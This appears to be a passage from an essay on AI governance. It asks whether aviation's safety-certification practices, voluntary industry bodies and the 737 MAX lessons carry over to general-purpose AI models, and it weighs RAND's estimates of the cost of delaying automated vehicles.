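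A safety case is closer to what aviation and Waymo use. The argument for extending it to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, is that companies in other dangerous industries can justify a system with tests, analysis and operating limits instead of a proof, and AI developers could do the same. Researchers were still debating what such a case should rest on in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), whose references include a template for an "inability" argument about cyberattacks. This type of argument holds that a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. It requires no sacrifice from the developer while it remains true. The developer's willingness to give something up matters only once the model improves and the developer has to find another argument or hold the model back.

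Others recommend aviation's institutions for AI. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) argue in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* that industry groups were key to making aviation and nuclear power safer, so AI developers could reduce risks through similar voluntary bodies. The University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025) stresses anonymous reporting, which lets anyone who works in US aviation report a problem without fear of punishment. Analysts then study the pooled reports for signs of future accidents. According to the article, a passenger's risk of dying on a US airline is less than 1 in 98 million.

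AI developers could adopt both practices without giving up any capability, which makes them the easiest part of the precedent to copy. But voluntary groups in aviation work alongside regulators who can ground an aircraft, so it is hard to tell how much the groups would have achieved alone.

### Which of aviation's conditions hold

Aviation companies could afford to hold learned systems back because of several favourable conditions. General-purpose models mostly lack them.

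| Condition | Aviation | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a bounded function | Finding a runway, estimating a weight | No, though a product built on a model may have one |
| A certified alternative is already in service | Pilots, conventional avionics | Partly: people and older software can do many of the tasks, usually without certification |
| An authority can refuse entry | The FAA and EASA | Not in the US or EU, where no authority certifies models before release |
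| Failures are visible and investigated | Crashes are obvious, and official investigators examine them | Partly: some failures are public, but many happen in private |
| The same rules apply to rivals | Largely, within each market | No |

A company can create a bounded function by limiting what it sells. Similarly, EASA considers language models for specific jobs but excludes artificial general intelligence. If a hospital uses a model only to summarise patient records, engineers can describe the task, collect representative records and test the summaries. But the limit protects only that hospital's patients, because someone else can use the same underlying model for another purpose.

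People wrote software and diagnosed illnesses before these models existed, and having that alternative makes it easier for society to wait. It helps the developer much less. An aircraft manufacturer that leaves out a learned runway detector still has an aircraft to sell, but a company whose main product is the model loses most of its business if it withholds the model. It can keep selling an older version as long as its competitors are not selling something better.

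Hunt's explanation of why companies behave well also depends on failures being visible. A plane crash leaves wreckage and a flight recorder, and the manufacturer is known. A patient who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot may never find out it was wrong, let alone report it. A later commentary in Fortune, from around the release of GPT-4.5, complained that the United States had no systematic way of learning from AI failures. It is also unclear whether one developer's accident would put customers off all AI products, as a crash can put passengers off flying.

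Legislators could supply some of the missing conditions. They could create an authority that can refuse approval, require developers to report failures, and apply the same rules to every company in a market, though companies abroad would be harder to regulate. But legislation cannot give a general-purpose model a bounded function without making it less general, and learning assurance depends on a bounded function more than on any other condition.

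### The Boeing 737 MAX and commercial pressure

Even a regime with all five conditions can fail. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The function that caused the crashes contained no machine learning.

The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months. Its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), was written by the staff of the Democratic majority and discusses competitive pressure in its history of the aircraft. The report blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The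 committee also criticised production pressures and Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, according to Business Jet Traveler.

Commercial pressure can weaken a regime through assumptions like these without anyone openly breaking a rule. If pilots need longer to correct a failure than engineers assumed when they graded its severity, the grade is too low and the requirements based on it are too weak. A company in a hurry has a reason to prefer the optimistic assumption, and its own employees do much of the FAA's checking. The committee's findings make it hard to argue that certification protects a company's safety decisions from its commercial interests. However, they do not establish how much of the error came from commercial pressure, since engineers with plenty of time can also misjudge how quickly pilots will respond.

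The FAA approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of the 737, by amending an existing certificate, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). AI developers replace their models far more often than Boeing replaces its aircraft. An authority that had to approve each version would face constant requests to treat the next one as a minor change, even though retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways that nobody has documented.

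Hunt takes the 737 MAX crashes as evidence that aviation punishes carelessness. It did punish Boeing, but the prospect of punishment had not prevented the crashes. The response afterwards worked better. Authorities grounded the aircraft worldwide, and it was still out of service in March 2020, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation* (2020). A government could similarly order a company to switch off an AI model that runs on the company's own computers, but it could not do much about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

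### What waiting costs

Holding back a product can also cause deaths, if the product would have saved lives. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) tried to estimate these deaths for automated cars. Their model, developed at the research organisation RAND, predicts US road deaths over time under policies that allow the cars on sale once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

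Nobody knows how fast people would buy such cars or how fast the cars would improve, so the researchers compared 500 scenarios. In the long term, waiting resulted in a similar number of deaths at best, and in some scenarios it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions. Canadian Underwriter reports the difference as thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

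A much simpler calculation shows where the larger numbers come from. If people would cause *H* deaths a year by driving everywhere themselves, and automated cars take over a share *s* of the driving and are safer by a fraction *r*, then

lives saved per year = H × s × r.

If *H* is 36,000 and *s* is one-fifth, cars that are 10% safer save 720 lives a year, or 7,200 over ten years, while cars that are 90% safer save 6,480 a year. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having the 90% safer cars sooner, and the estimates depend heavily on the assumption that cars improve faster once they are on the road. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* gives this faster improvement as a reason for introducing them early.

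An early release could have the opposite effect if it went badly. With the same invented figures, a public backlash that delayed the 90% safer cars by two years would lead to 12,960 additional deaths, more than the early cars had prevented in ten years. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM that was not a direct reply to RAND, Lala, Landwehr and Meyer warned that rushing to market without proper attention to the design of life-critical systems could set automated driving back. They also calculated that cars only as safe as human drivers would kill about 36,500 Americans a year. Human drivers already cause about that many deaths, and RAND's permissive policy requires cars to be somewhat safer, so the figure is a weaker objection than it sounds. But people may be less forgiving of deaths caused by a company's software than of deaths caused by other drivers, and a backlash depends on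 their reaction more than on the total number of deaths.

Companies can also improve driverless cars before fully releasing them. Tesla gathers experience while owners supervise, and Waymo uses simulation and a limited service area. If cars improve nearly as fast under such restrictions, delaying full release leads to far fewer extra deaths than RAND's worst scenarios suggest.

The permissive policy has a practical problem too, because somebody has to establish that a car is 10% safer. Suppose average drivers would cause *D* deaths over the test distance and the automated cars cause exactly 0.9 × *D*. To show with 95% confidence that the difference is not chance, it has to exceed the likely random variation:

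0.1 × D > 1.645 × √(0.9 × D).

This requires *D* to be about 244. At one death per 92 million miles, roughly the US rate, the cars would have to drive 22 billion miles, nearly 400 times the distance in the published study of Waymo's crashes, and would kill about 219 people. A regulator could not demand this before release, so it would have to extrapolate from less serious crashes or rely on a safety case. A 90% improvement is far easier to demonstrate. A strict threshold may therefore be partly a way of dealing with weak evidence, not just a preference for perfection. RAND's comparison leaves this out because its model assumes each car's safety is known.

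The objection applies to AI systems that would replace something dangerous. EASA accepts a limited form of it in its policy on net safety benefit. If a model gave better medical advice than patients can get now, delaying it would harm them, and researchers could estimate by how much. The objection is harder to apply to the dangers that worry Dalrymple and colleagues, which include human extinction. RAND could compare policies by adding up deaths over decades because engineers can still build safer cars after any crash. If an AI system caused a disaster that people could not recover from, there would be no later improvements to offset the loss. How much weight this difference deserves depends on how likely such a disaster is, and researchers have no equivalent of road statistics for estimating that.
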